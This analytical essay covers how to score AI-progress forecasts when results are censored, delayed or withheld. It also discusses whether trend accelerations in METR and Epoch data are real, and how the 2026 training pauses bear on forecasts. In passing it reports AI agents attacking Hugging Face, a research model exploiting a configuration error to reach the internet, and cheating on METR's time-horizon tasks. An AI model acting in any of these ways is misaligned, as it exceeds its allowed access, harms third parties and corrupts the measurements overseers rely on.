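
Ada scores better than Ben on the month of publication and the month of measurement, but Ben scores better on whether the ability existed by the end of March, because he gave the first three months a 30 percent probability and she gave them 25 percent.

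Both forecasts also give no probability to dates before January 2026. That makes sense for a result METR had yet to publish, but a developer might already have had such a model in private. If this came to light, both forecasts would get an infinite log score on a question about when the ability first existed. Forecasts for such questions should leave some probability for past dates.

A late result can make interim scores wrong even when its date eventually becomes known. At the end of April, METR's page still showed no three-hour horizon. An evaluator scoring the forecasts that day would have used −ln(1 − F(c)), which gives Ada and Ben 0.51 each. Someone who had put 80 percent on May or later would have scored 0.22. These interim scores were right if the question was about publication but wrong if it was about measurement, because METR already had its result.

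When results take time to appear, scoring early favors forecasts of slow progress. For Mythos Preview, the delay was between five and ten weeks. If that is typical, an evaluator who scores measurement dates in late June should count only events up to mid-April, and score later weeks once the reports have had time to appear. METR doesn't promise to publish within any fixed period, so the mid-April cutoff is a guess.

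*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that the log score stays proper when dates are right-censored. If observation always stops at a fixed date c, this is because the possible results are every date up to c, plus "later than c", as in any question with many possible answers. The proof also allows the stopping date to vary, provided that, among cases with the same known features, it does not depend on when the event would have happened.

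A forecast is harder to score when it gives probabilities by the month and observation stops partway through one. Suppose the only source for a milestone closes on April 10 without having reported it. Ada's probability for later dates is between 60 and 75 percent, depending on how she would spread April's probability across the month, so her score is between 0.29 and 0.51. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) shows that an exact treatment requires the true probabilities within the month, which nobody knows. A simpler version treats the case as if observation had lasted until the end of the month. This works well only if the periods are short, and Yanagisawa's experiments suggest using more than 16 of them.

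### Wide and narrow intervals

Ada's scores of 1.39 and 2.12 come from the same forecast, so the lower score doesn't mean she forecast better. A wider interval contains more probability, which lowers the log score. Someone who knows nothing and spreads a forecast evenly over twelve months scores 2.48 if the evidence identifies the month, 1.39 if it identifies only the quarter, and 0.69 if it identifies only the half-year. A narrower interval raises the score. If Ada spreads her 15 percent for May evenly over its 31 days, she scores 5.33 when the evidence gives the exact date of May 8.

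Comparing Ada's average on vaguely dated milestones with someone else's average on precisely dated ones would therefore be a mistake. Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022), in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, found that the size of a censored log score depends on the time grid and the share of censored cases, but that the ranking of models stayed stable when they changed the grid. They recommend using one fine grid throughout and focusing on the ranking rather than the absolute score.

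Subtracting the score of a forecast spread evenly over the year helps a little. Ada then scores 0.36 if the answer is "in March" and 0 if it is "by the end of March". But with the wider interval she still gets no credit for thinking March more likely than January, because no adjustment can recover the missing information about the month.

### Numerical forecasts and lower bounds

Many AI forecasting questions have a numerical answer, such as the longest time horizon by the end of the year. The usual score for these forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the integral of (F(x) − H(x))² over all x. F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or less, and H(x) is 0 when x is below the actual value and 1 otherwise.

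CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

For each x, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the value be x or less?", and the CRPS adds these scores up over all x. A lower CRPS is better. If someone forecasts a single number with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the actual value.

For a forecast divided into date brackets, the ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores at the bracket boundaries. If publication happens in May, Ada scores 0.44 and Ben 0.55 across the five month-ends from January to May. Unlike the log score, the ranked probability score also gives credit for probability placed close to the correct bracket. If Ada had moved her April probability to January, her log score for May would still be 1.90, but her ranked probability score would worsen to 0.64.

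When the outcome is known only as a lower bound, such as METR's "at least 16 hours" for the 50 percent time horizon of Mythos Preview, part of the CRPS can't be calculated. As an invented example, one forecast spreads its probability evenly from 8 to 24 hours, and another from 16 to 48 hours.

| Actual time horizon | CRPS of the 8–24 hour forecast | CRPS of the 16–48 hour forecast |
|---|---|---|
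| 16 hours | 1.3 | 10.7 |
| 24 hours | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| 55 hours | 36.3 | 17.7 |

The lower forecast is better if the true value is below about 23.5 hours, and the higher one is better above that. A result of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with either case. Because it sets no upper bound on the true value, it also sets no limit on either forecast's score.

Rindt and colleagues show that an extension called the survival-CRPS isn't proper. It leaves out the part of the integral above 16 hours whenever the result is only a lower bound. If METR reports only "16 or more", it makes no difference how far above 16 hours a forecaster placed probability, and if METR measures a smaller value, that probability worsens the score. A forecaster therefore does best by moving all of it down to exactly 16 hours, in effect predicting that no model will exceed the limit of the test. In one of their simulated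 examples, a false distribution scored 1.6 and the true one 3.9, where lower is better.

An evaluator can avoid this by announcing a ceiling in advance and scoring every result, including the exact ones, only on the range up to that ceiling. With a ceiling of 16 hours, the lower forecast in the table scores 0.67 and the higher one 0. This is fair because only the lower forecast gave any chance to values below 16. But the evaluator can no longer tell from the score whether 20 hours or 200 was the better guess. If the ceiling is 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, both forecasts score very close to zero.

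A lower bound can nearly settle which of two forecasts was closer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median forecasts for the longest 80 percent time horizon by the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR's figure of 3.1 hours then set a minimum for the answer more than seven months before the deadline. If we score each median as a single number, the public could beat the experts only if the final figure stayed below 3.2 hours. The lower bound does not show whether the experts or the superforecasters were closer, because that depends on whether the final figure is above 3.45 hours.

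### Weighting the questions that stay visible

Voiding every question without a known answer can distort a score even when the reason the answers are missing has nothing to do with AI progress. Imagine 100 questions, each about whether a different milestone will happen by the end of the year. Thirty of the milestones happen by June 30. Then an outside tester runs out of money, and half of the 70 open questions lose their only source of answers. Twenty of those 70 milestones happen in the second half of the year, and the evaluator sees 10.

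Of the 100 milestones, 50 happened. The evaluator sees the outcomes of only 65, of which 40, or 62 percent, happened. This rate is too high because milestones that happened early had less time to disappear from view. On the visible questions, a forecaster who always said 60 percent gets a Brier score of 0.237 and beats a forecaster who always said 50 percent, the true rate, and gets 0.25.

The standard remedy comes from Graf and colleagues (1999), in *Assessment and comparison of prognostic classification schemes for survival data*. It gives each visible case a weight of 1/G, where G is the chance that a case like it was still under observation when its answer became known. For a forecast p and an outcome y of 1 or 0, the weighted score is

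(p − y)² / G

The evaluator adds up the weighted scores and divides by the total number of questions, including the hidden ones, which contribute zero to the sum. In the example, the 30 early milestones have a weight of 1 because no questions were hidden yet. The other visible questions have a weight of 2 because half of the questions like them were hidden. The weighted totals are 30 + (10 × 2) = 50 milestones that happened and 25 × 2 = 50 that didn't. The 60 percent forecaster now scores 0.26 and falls behind.

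All this assumes that the tester's closure is unrelated to the milestones, a condition known in survival analysis as independent censoring. Each visible question is weighted to represent similar hidden ones, so the hidden questions must have the same chance of a Yes as the visible ones.

Developers probably hide more results in cybersecurity than in mathematics. If cybersecurity milestones also arrive at a different pace, a single set of weights for all fields gives the wrong answer, even when closures are random within each field. Rindt and colleagues constructed a similar case in which a false distribution got a better Brier score (0.204) than the true one (0.220). The evaluator could estimate separate weights for each field, but that requires a model of which results developers hide, and judging that model is the same problem the evaluator started with. Yanagisawa's versions of the Brier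 and ranked probability scores have a similar difficulty because they are proper only if certain weights are correct, and those weights depend on the true distribution of the event.

Weights also become unstable as fewer questions remain. If only a tenth of the questions are visible at the deadline, each counts ten times, and one surprising outcome can decide the ranking. In simulations by Zobolas and colleagues, the weighted Brier score did not distinguish well between good and bad models at late dates. They recommend at least 50 to 100 cases for a reliable evaluation, but most surveys of AI progress have about a dozen questions.

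### When developers withhold capable models

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview largely because of its capabilities. This is informative censoring, meaning that the reason the result is missing is related to the result itself. Weights can't correct for this, as a small example shows.

A forecaster gives a 50 percent chance to each of ten milestones. Six happen, so the forecaster was somewhat too cautious. But developers withhold the models behind three of the six, and the evaluator voids those three questions. Of the seven questions left, three resolve Yes. The observed rate is now 3/7, or 43 percent, which makes the forecaster look too bold.

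The evaluator might try to correct for the three missing questions out of ten by giving each visible one a weight of 10/7. Since all seven get the same weight, the rate is still 43 percent. The correct weights would be 2 for each visible Yes, because half of the Yes answers are hidden, and 1 for each No, which would give 6/10. But to find these weights, the evaluator would have to know how many of the hidden questions were a Yes, and could then calculate the rate without weights.

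Counting the hidden questions as "nothing has happened yet" is even worse, because it lowers the observed rate to 30 percent. This would also make the log score unreliable, because the proof that it is proper requires independent censoring too.

When the time of censoring depends on the time of the event, more data can narrow the confidence interval for a score without moving it closer to the true score. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026) simulated such cases in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*. In their worst set-up, the weighted method's 95 percent confidence interval contained the true score in 64 percent of simulations with 250 cases, but only 12 percent with 1,000 cases.

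Another approach is to assume a particular relationship between the event and the censoring. In *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025) use a copula, a formula that specifies how strongly two uncertain quantities move together. They use it to estimate when each hidden event probably happened, then compute a Brier score. They tested the method on twelve data sets with artificial censoring, so they knew the right answers. Its error was on average 12 to 16 percent smaller than the weighted score's, and it often did better even when they deliberately chose the wrong copula.

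This is a decent improvement for a hospital with thousands of patients, but it would be hard to justify for AI milestones. The observed data generally can't show which copula is right, because different relationships can produce the same observations. A medical researcher can at least draw on other studies of why patients drop out, but only a few cases of withheld AI models are publicly known, and developers gave different reasons for them. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was unreliable, so we can't assume that withheld models are always more capable.

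### The best and worst possible scores

If nobody knows the hidden answers and no assumption about them is convincing, the evaluator can calculate the score for every possible combination of answers and report the lowest and highest. The table shows these two scores for three forecasters, each of whom gave one probability to all ten milestones in the example. The last column shows the score based on the true answers, which the evaluator doesn't have.

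| Forecast on every question | Brier, seven visible questions | Best possible, all ten | Worst possible, all ten | True Brier, all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.274 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| 40% | 0.246 | 0.220 | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 10% | 0.353 | 0.250 | 0.490 | 0.490 |

On the visible questions, the 40 percent forecaster scores better than the 60 percent forecaster, although 60 percent was exactly right. The ranges show that this ranking is uncertain. They are wider for more extreme forecasts, because a hidden answer can change the Brier score of a forecast p by |1 − 2p|, which is 0.2 for a forecast of 60 percent and 0.8 for 10 percent. A forecast of 50 percent gets the same score whatever the answer, so its range has no width, but that only makes the forecast easier to score, not better.

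Comparing the separate ranges is too cautious, however, because forecasters can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap. The ranges of the 40 and 10 percent forecasters overlap between 0.250 and 0.280. The 40 percent forecaster gets 0.280 only if all three hidden milestones happened, and the 10 percent forecaster gets 0.250 only if none did, so these two scores can't occur together. Komiyama and Matsuda therefore bound the difference between two scores, using the same hidden outcomes for both forecasters.

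For each milestone that happened, the 40 percent forecaster's Brier score is 0.45 lower than the 10 percent forecaster's, and for each one that didn't, it is 0.15 higher. Averaged over all ten questions, the 40 percent forecaster is ahead by 0.21 if all three hidden milestones happened and by 0.03 if none did, so the evaluator can rank 40 percent above 10 percent. Between the 60 and 40 percent forecasters, the 60 percent forecaster leads by 0.04 if all three happened, but the 40 percent forecaster leads by 0.08 if none did, so the evaluator should leave those two unranked.

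Stating what would decide an unresolved comparison lets readers see which assumption the ranking depends on. The 60 and 40 percent forecasters tie if two of the three hidden milestones happened, and the 60 percent forecaster wins only if all three did. A reader who thinks the developers withheld those models because they were so capable may find that quite plausible, while one who thinks the models were unreliable may not.

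Several questions about the same milestone need more care because their answers depend on each other. Suppose a source stops reporting at the end of January, and the evaluator has to score Ada on whether the milestone happened by the end of February, March, April and May. Her probabilities were 13, 25, 40 and 55 percent. The worst possible history for her is that the milestone happened in February, which gives a total Brier score of 1.88. Taking the worst answer to each question separately gives 1.98, but this combines Yes for February, March and April with No for May, which is impossible because a milestone can't be undone.

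The usefulness of such ranges depends mostly on how much data is missing. In Komiyama and Matsuda's simulations of a single model, the true score was about 0.153. The range was about 0.02 wide when a tenth of the cases were censored, 0.07 when three tenths were, and between 0.12 and 0.14 when half were. They also compared prediction models on three real data sets, but their tests confirmed the weighted method's ranking on only one, a set of early mortgage repayments with few censored cases. AI evaluators should expect many of their comparisons to be inconclusive too.

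Ada's and Ben's forecasts are one such case if the question is in which month a model first had a three-hour horizon. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, and the ability may have existed earlier. If it first appeared in March, Ada's log score is better by 0.18. Ben's is better by 0.22 if it appeared in February, and by 0.69 if it appeared in January. Ben's better score for "by the end of March" applies only to that broader question. Until a developer gives a more precise date, we can't tell whose forecast of the month scored better.

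## Has progress changed pace, or only what is published?

Many forecasts of AI capability extend a trend. The forecaster plots the capability of the best models against their release dates, draws a line through the points and extends it to see when it will reach a milestone. Later models may fall below the line because progress has slowed, because developers have begun to hold models back for longer, or because testers have switched to a different test. The last two can put models below the line even if AI is improving as fast as before.

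### Tests for a structural break

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates a series, after which a trend fitted to earlier data no longer holds. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed a test for a break at a known date, such as the launch of a new type of model. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with the improvement expected by chance. Let S be the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ the sums around the lines before and after the date, n the number of models, and k the number of parameters per line (two, a level and a slope).

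F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

Suppose the squared errors of 20 models add up to 6 when the analyst fits one line and 4 when the analyst fits two. F is then (2 / 2) / (4 / 16), or 4. Chance alone gives an F above 3.6 only 5 percent of the time, so the analyst would report a break in the trend.

The date is usually unknown. An analyst who looks at the chart and picks the month where it seems to bend has in effect tried every month and kept the best one. A correction that Donald Andrews published in 1993 calculates F for every possible date except those near the ends, takes the largest value and compares it with a higher threshold. In a large sample, with the outer 15 percent of dates excluded, this threshold is about 5.9 instead of 3.0, so the F of 4 in the example would no longer be convincing. Andrews derived his thresholds for series without a time trend, so someone testing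 an AI trend line should find the right threshold by simulation.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this approach to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimize the total squared error, then tests whether adding one more break would improve the fit by more than expected by chance.

Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's 2009 test compares a forecasting model's errors on new data with its errors on the data used to fit it. If the new errors are larger on average by more than chance allows, the forecast has broken down. This is close to what an evaluator of AI forecasts wants to know, but noisier measurement can also cause a breakdown. METR's estimates have become much less precise as models approach the limit of its tasks, so a forecast of its next estimate could fail even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

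All these tests often miss a real break when the series is short. Suppose the doubling time of a capability falls from seven months to four, and a typical model lands a factor of 1.4 above or below the trend. With six models spread over the year before the change and six over the year after, a test for a change of slope at the known date would detect the change only about 27 percent of the time. With eleven models spread over two years on each side, it would succeed about 95 percent of the time. Both figures are lower if the analyst has to search for the date. Recent breaks, which forecasters care about most, are therefore the hardest to confirm.

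METR's original series included only 33 models, which were not a random sample. METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it, as OpenAI did when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. If the leading developer stopped granting early access, the best model METR has tested could fall behind the best model that exists. Testing more models from other developers wouldn't fix this. The simple versions of these statistical tests also treat errors as independent, but the models attempt the same tasks, so one badly designed task can affect many results at once.

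### How a delay imitates a break

Suppose capability doubles every four months, and developers begin to hold each new model back three months longer than before. New public models then reach only 2^(−3/4), or 59 percent, of the level they would otherwise have had on the same date. The best public result stays flat for three months and then rises as fast as before, along a lower line. Chow's test could detect a break here because the two lines have different levels, even though their slopes are the same. A single line fitted to the year before the change and the year after would give a doubling time of 4.9 months.

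A delay that keeps growing also changes the slope. If it grows from zero to four months over a year, the newest public model at the end of the year is one that the developer already had in month eight. The public sees two doublings instead of three, which is a doubling time of six months. In general, if the true doubling time is D and the delay grows by g months every month,

public doubling time = D / (1 − g)

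Here g is 4/12, so the apparent doubling time is 4 / (1 − 1/3) = 6 months. When the delay stops growing, the apparent doubling time returns to four months. If the delay shrinks, g is negative and progress looks faster than it is.

| Delay over the year | Doublings the public sees | Public doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 3 | 4 months |
| Grows from 0 to 4 months | 2 | 6 months |
| Shrinks from 4 months to 0 | 4 | 3 months |

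A slow year followed by a fast one could be entirely due to release policy, if developers first lengthen the delay between building a model and releasing it, then shorten it. Shortening the delay can make progress look faster than it is only until developers have released everything they have. After that, published results can improve only as fast as capability does. Lengthening the delay can make progress look slower than it is for as long as developers keep lengthening it.

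### METR's doubling times

METR (2026) gives doubling times for the 50 percent time horizon under both the original task suite of March 2025 and the larger Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January 2026. The ranges are confidence intervals.

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, using the original estimates for the three oldest models |
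| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Trends measured from later starting years show faster growth. In a forecast, extending the 197-day trend for a year multiplies the time horizon by 3.6, while extending the 89-day trend multiplies it by 17. The pattern appears under both suites, which suggests a real acceleration. However, METR gives no interval for the figures since 2024, which depend on the fewest models.

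Changing the task suite alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. These two revisions alone make growth over the roughly 29 months between the models' releases look faster, which shortens the doubling time.

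| GPT-4 estimate | GPT-5 estimate | Doublings between them | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | Original suite | 4.7 | 6.2 months |
| Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 5.3 | 5.4 months |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 months |

Neither model changed between the rows. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. The new 131-day figure is just inside the old confidence interval, but METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites have most of their tasks in common.

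The middle row shows what happens if a tester doesn't rerun the older model. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original series. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available. Others needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, or had been too far behind the best models at launch to affect the trend. METR ran the new tasks on o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 before they were retired, but had to use its old testing software. This probably made little difference, since o3's time horizon on the same tasks was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 minutes with the new.

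According to its update log, METR revised the series again in March 2026 to correct a mistake in regularisation, a penalty in the fitting procedure that flattens the curve relating success to task length. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, 2026). At a doubling time of four months, a 20 percent cut equals about 1.3 months of progress, which could make a correct forecast wrong.

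METR also examined errors in its estimates of how long the tasks take people. Its analyst added more random error to the task lengths, watched how the results changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the results without error. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent time horizon by 36 percent, to 7 hours and 38 minutes. It made little difference for models before Opus 4.5, and an error that inflates only the newest results makes a steady trend appear to accelerate.

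In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) warned in April that the apparent acceleration on METR's chart might be a statistical artefact of this kind. He put GPT-5, from August 2025, at 3 hours and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 12 hours, which is two doublings in six months. With the adjusted figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be about four and a half months instead of three. METR's analyst stresses that the adjustment is very uncertain, so it gives a reason to doubt the acceleration but not a better estimate of it.

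The next results don't settle the question. METR could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating. Newsroom America reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially on the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November. That is evidence against a large slowdown on tasks whose results a computer can check. But the tasks have changed again, so a forecaster shouldn't compare a time horizon from November with one from May unless METR has measured both models on the same suite.

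### The acceleration in Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a 90 percent acceleration. It also finds a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024.

Epoch AI dated the acceleration by fitting a line with one bend and finding the bend date that best matched the scores. It acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. The slope before the bend in April 2024 is also uncertain. The data start in December 2021, and Epoch urges caution about estimates from before 2023, which cover almost half of the period before the bend.

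Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the acceleration more thoroughly. It fits eight types of curve to four measures of progress: Epoch's index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks. One of the eight is a straight line that may bend once. Epoch decides whether to include the bend using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A bend adds two parameters, its date and the new slope. With 20 models, the criterion would favour the bend if it cut the sum of squared errors by more than about 26 percent. A cut of that size gives an F statistic of 2.8, which would be too low to pass Chow's test even if the date of the bend were known in advance.

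Epoch's main comparison is stricter because it tests each curve on results that were not used to fit it. Epoch fits the curve to results up to a given date, measures its errors over the following six months, then adds another result and repeats. On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

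The jump in scores may explain why Epoch dates the acceleration to April 2024, although OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September. A line with a bend has no gaps, so if the scores jump, the best-fitting line may have to steepen before the jump to reach the later scores. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat April as the month when something happened inside the companies.

Release policy can't plausibly explain an acceleration this large. If capability had kept growing by 8 points a year, the delay before release would have had to shrink by 10.5 months every year for public models to gain 15 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the faster trend has been linear since September 2024, at 14 points a year, in data that run into September 2026. Even at that slower rate, the delay would have had to shrink by 18 months over two years. Developers would have needed private models in 2024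 that were at least a year and a half ahead of the public ones, and would then have had to close nearly all of that gap.

The choice of benchmarks is a more serious problem. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Epoch warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. It also filled in daily values between releases to test whether more frequent releases had made progress look faster, and its conclusion held. But those values still depend on release dates, so the test cannot detect a change in how long developers wait before releasing models.

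In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record 174 for Fable 5.2 in November, above the pre-GPT-6 Astra trend. At 14 points a year, the eight-point difference equals almost seven months of progress. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 4 change in the index's method to a Bayesian statistical model, so an evaluator should compare both models under the same method before calling the jump a new acceleration.

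### SWE-bench Verified loses a reporter

A series of benchmark scores can also lose one of its main contributors. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems used in AI Digest's survey. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its models often failed, and reported that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

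The audit casts doubt on the series before February as well as after. The faulty tests affect about 82 of the 500 problems. If they rejected all of a model's correct solutions to those problems, the model could score no higher than about 84 percent. As models approach that level, the curve flattens even if they are still improving. Models that have memorised solutions can score higher without being better programmers, which steepens the curve.

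The best published score also falls behind when a developer stops reporting its results. If OpenAI and a rival take turns setting records, with a new one every two months, the current record is one month old on average. If OpenAI then stops reporting, a new record comes only every four months and the average age rises to two months. This has much the same effect as a one-month delay in releases, because the trend in published scores shifts down once and then rises at the same rate as before. A forecaster who predicted the best published score would still lose points, even though OpenAI's models were no worse at programming than before.

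### Checks that separate the explanations

A real slowdown, a growing delay and a change of test can all flatten the public series, but they affect other series differently.

| Cause of the flattening | Series dated by first measurement | Older models on the current test | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability is growing more slowly | Flattens too | Keep the same relative scores | Probably flatten, perhaps later |
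| The delay before release is growing | Keeps its slope if testers have early access | Keep the same relative scores | Keep their slope at first |
| The test has changed | Flattens too | Relative scores change | Flatten if they take the new test |

Claude Mythos Preview appeared on METR's page 73 days after Anthropic's staff could first use it, which is 0.6 doublings at a doubling time of four months. Using the earlier date makes the same result look about 1.5 times as good relative to a fixed trend line. An evaluator with both dates for every model could also fit a trend to each set of dates and estimate how fast the delay is growing. A doubling time of four months by first measurement and six months by release would mean the delay grew by a third of a month every month. Such estimates are hard to make because METR's log gives publication dates, and developers rarely disclose when their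 staff first used a model.

**Public and restricted models in separate fits.** Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch's index, and the trend it shows depends heavily on which models and break date the analyst chooses. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, lists how the slope changes with three possible break dates.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
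|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The slope before the break hardly changes, but the latest date more than doubles the slope after it, because so few models remain to determine it. Outsiders using Epoch's public index put Mythos Preview on the existing trend, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

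Later data make a lasting acceleration at Anthropic more likely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal models, and Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that three of these scored higher than any public model. METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by the old pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out.

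If an analyst dates public models by their release and internal ones by when staff could first use them, the internal ones will look too far ahead. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after its staff got access. Moving the last point of a one-year series by six weeks changes the measured growth by about 12 percent. That could explain the difference between METR's 1.9 and Anthropic's 1.7, but not a near doubling.

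Anthropic's acceleration is harder to reconcile with the straight line in Epoch's public index. If a growing delay were the only reason for the difference, Anthropic's public models would have fallen almost six months further behind its internal ones in a year. But Anthropic's estimate was already 1.7 without the newest unreleased models, so the choice of benchmarks probably explains more of the difference. Epoch's index also follows the best model from any developer, and one company can speed up without the whole field doing so. According to Infobae, METR also cautions that Anthropic's index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

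A tester who changes the tasks should run several earlier models on the new ones, including some from well before the change. One recent model isn't enough, because a new suite can shift the estimates for different models in opposite directions, as METR's did for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The tester has to run closed models before their developers retire them, so it may be worth trying candidate tasks on an old model even before the new suite is finished.

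Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models, and the developers can't withdraw copies people already have. These models provide a partial check on whether closed models have stopped improving as quickly or are just being released later. In October, Mantell and Stewart estimated that the best open-weight model was about as capable in cybersecurity as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier. If developers of closed models began holding them back four months longer while real progress continued, the gap between open-weight and released closed models would shrink to two or three months, and open-weight models would keep improving at the same rate.

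A shrinking gap can also mean that open-weight developers are catching up. A steady gap doesn't rule out a delay, because some open-weight developers train on the output of closed models, and restrictions on those models could slow both groups. The comparison is most useful in fields where public closed models refuse requests. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Outsiders can repeat such a test on the same model years later, with the same safeguards or none.

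## Should a forecaster lose marks for not foreseeing a pause?

Interrupting training can delay a capability itself, and OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026. Few forecasters had said in advance whether their dates allowed for this. If a capability arrives later than predicted, a forecaster who didn't specify may have misjudged the technology or only what the companies would do.

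### What stopped, and what carried on

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On July 20 the company shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with tight restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the largest planned run remained paused after that. It restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

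OpenAI further restricted work on GPT-6 Astra from August 7, allowing it only in the company's most secure research environments, when early evidence suggested that the model might have Critical cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

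OpenAI's second pause began on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on October 23. If a forecasting question had asked whether training would resume by October 15, the correct answer would have been yes, but outsiders would not have learned this until eight days after the deadline.

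Anthropic's interruption came later and had a different cause. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

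| Developer and period | What stopped | What continued or came back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July 20 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, for two weeks; the largest run until August 28 | Some research, under tighter controls |
| OpenAI, from August 7 | Work on Astra outside the most secure environments | Training of other models |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Both, without internet access |
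| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Other research, and sales of existing models |

Neither company stopped all AI development. Amodei (2026) disclosed the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A question on whether Anthropic would "pause training" in 2026 could therefore reasonably be answered yes or no.

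The interruptions probably slowed progress less than their length suggests. In the week after August 7, the computing power OpenAI gave Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 percent, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calculates that this increase offset about 85 percent of the fall. Astra-class models had therefore used about a quarter of the total before then, and the total fell by only about 2 percent. The July shutdown was more serious. OpenAI describes a "sharp decline" in computing power for reinforcement learning at that time, but gives no percentage.

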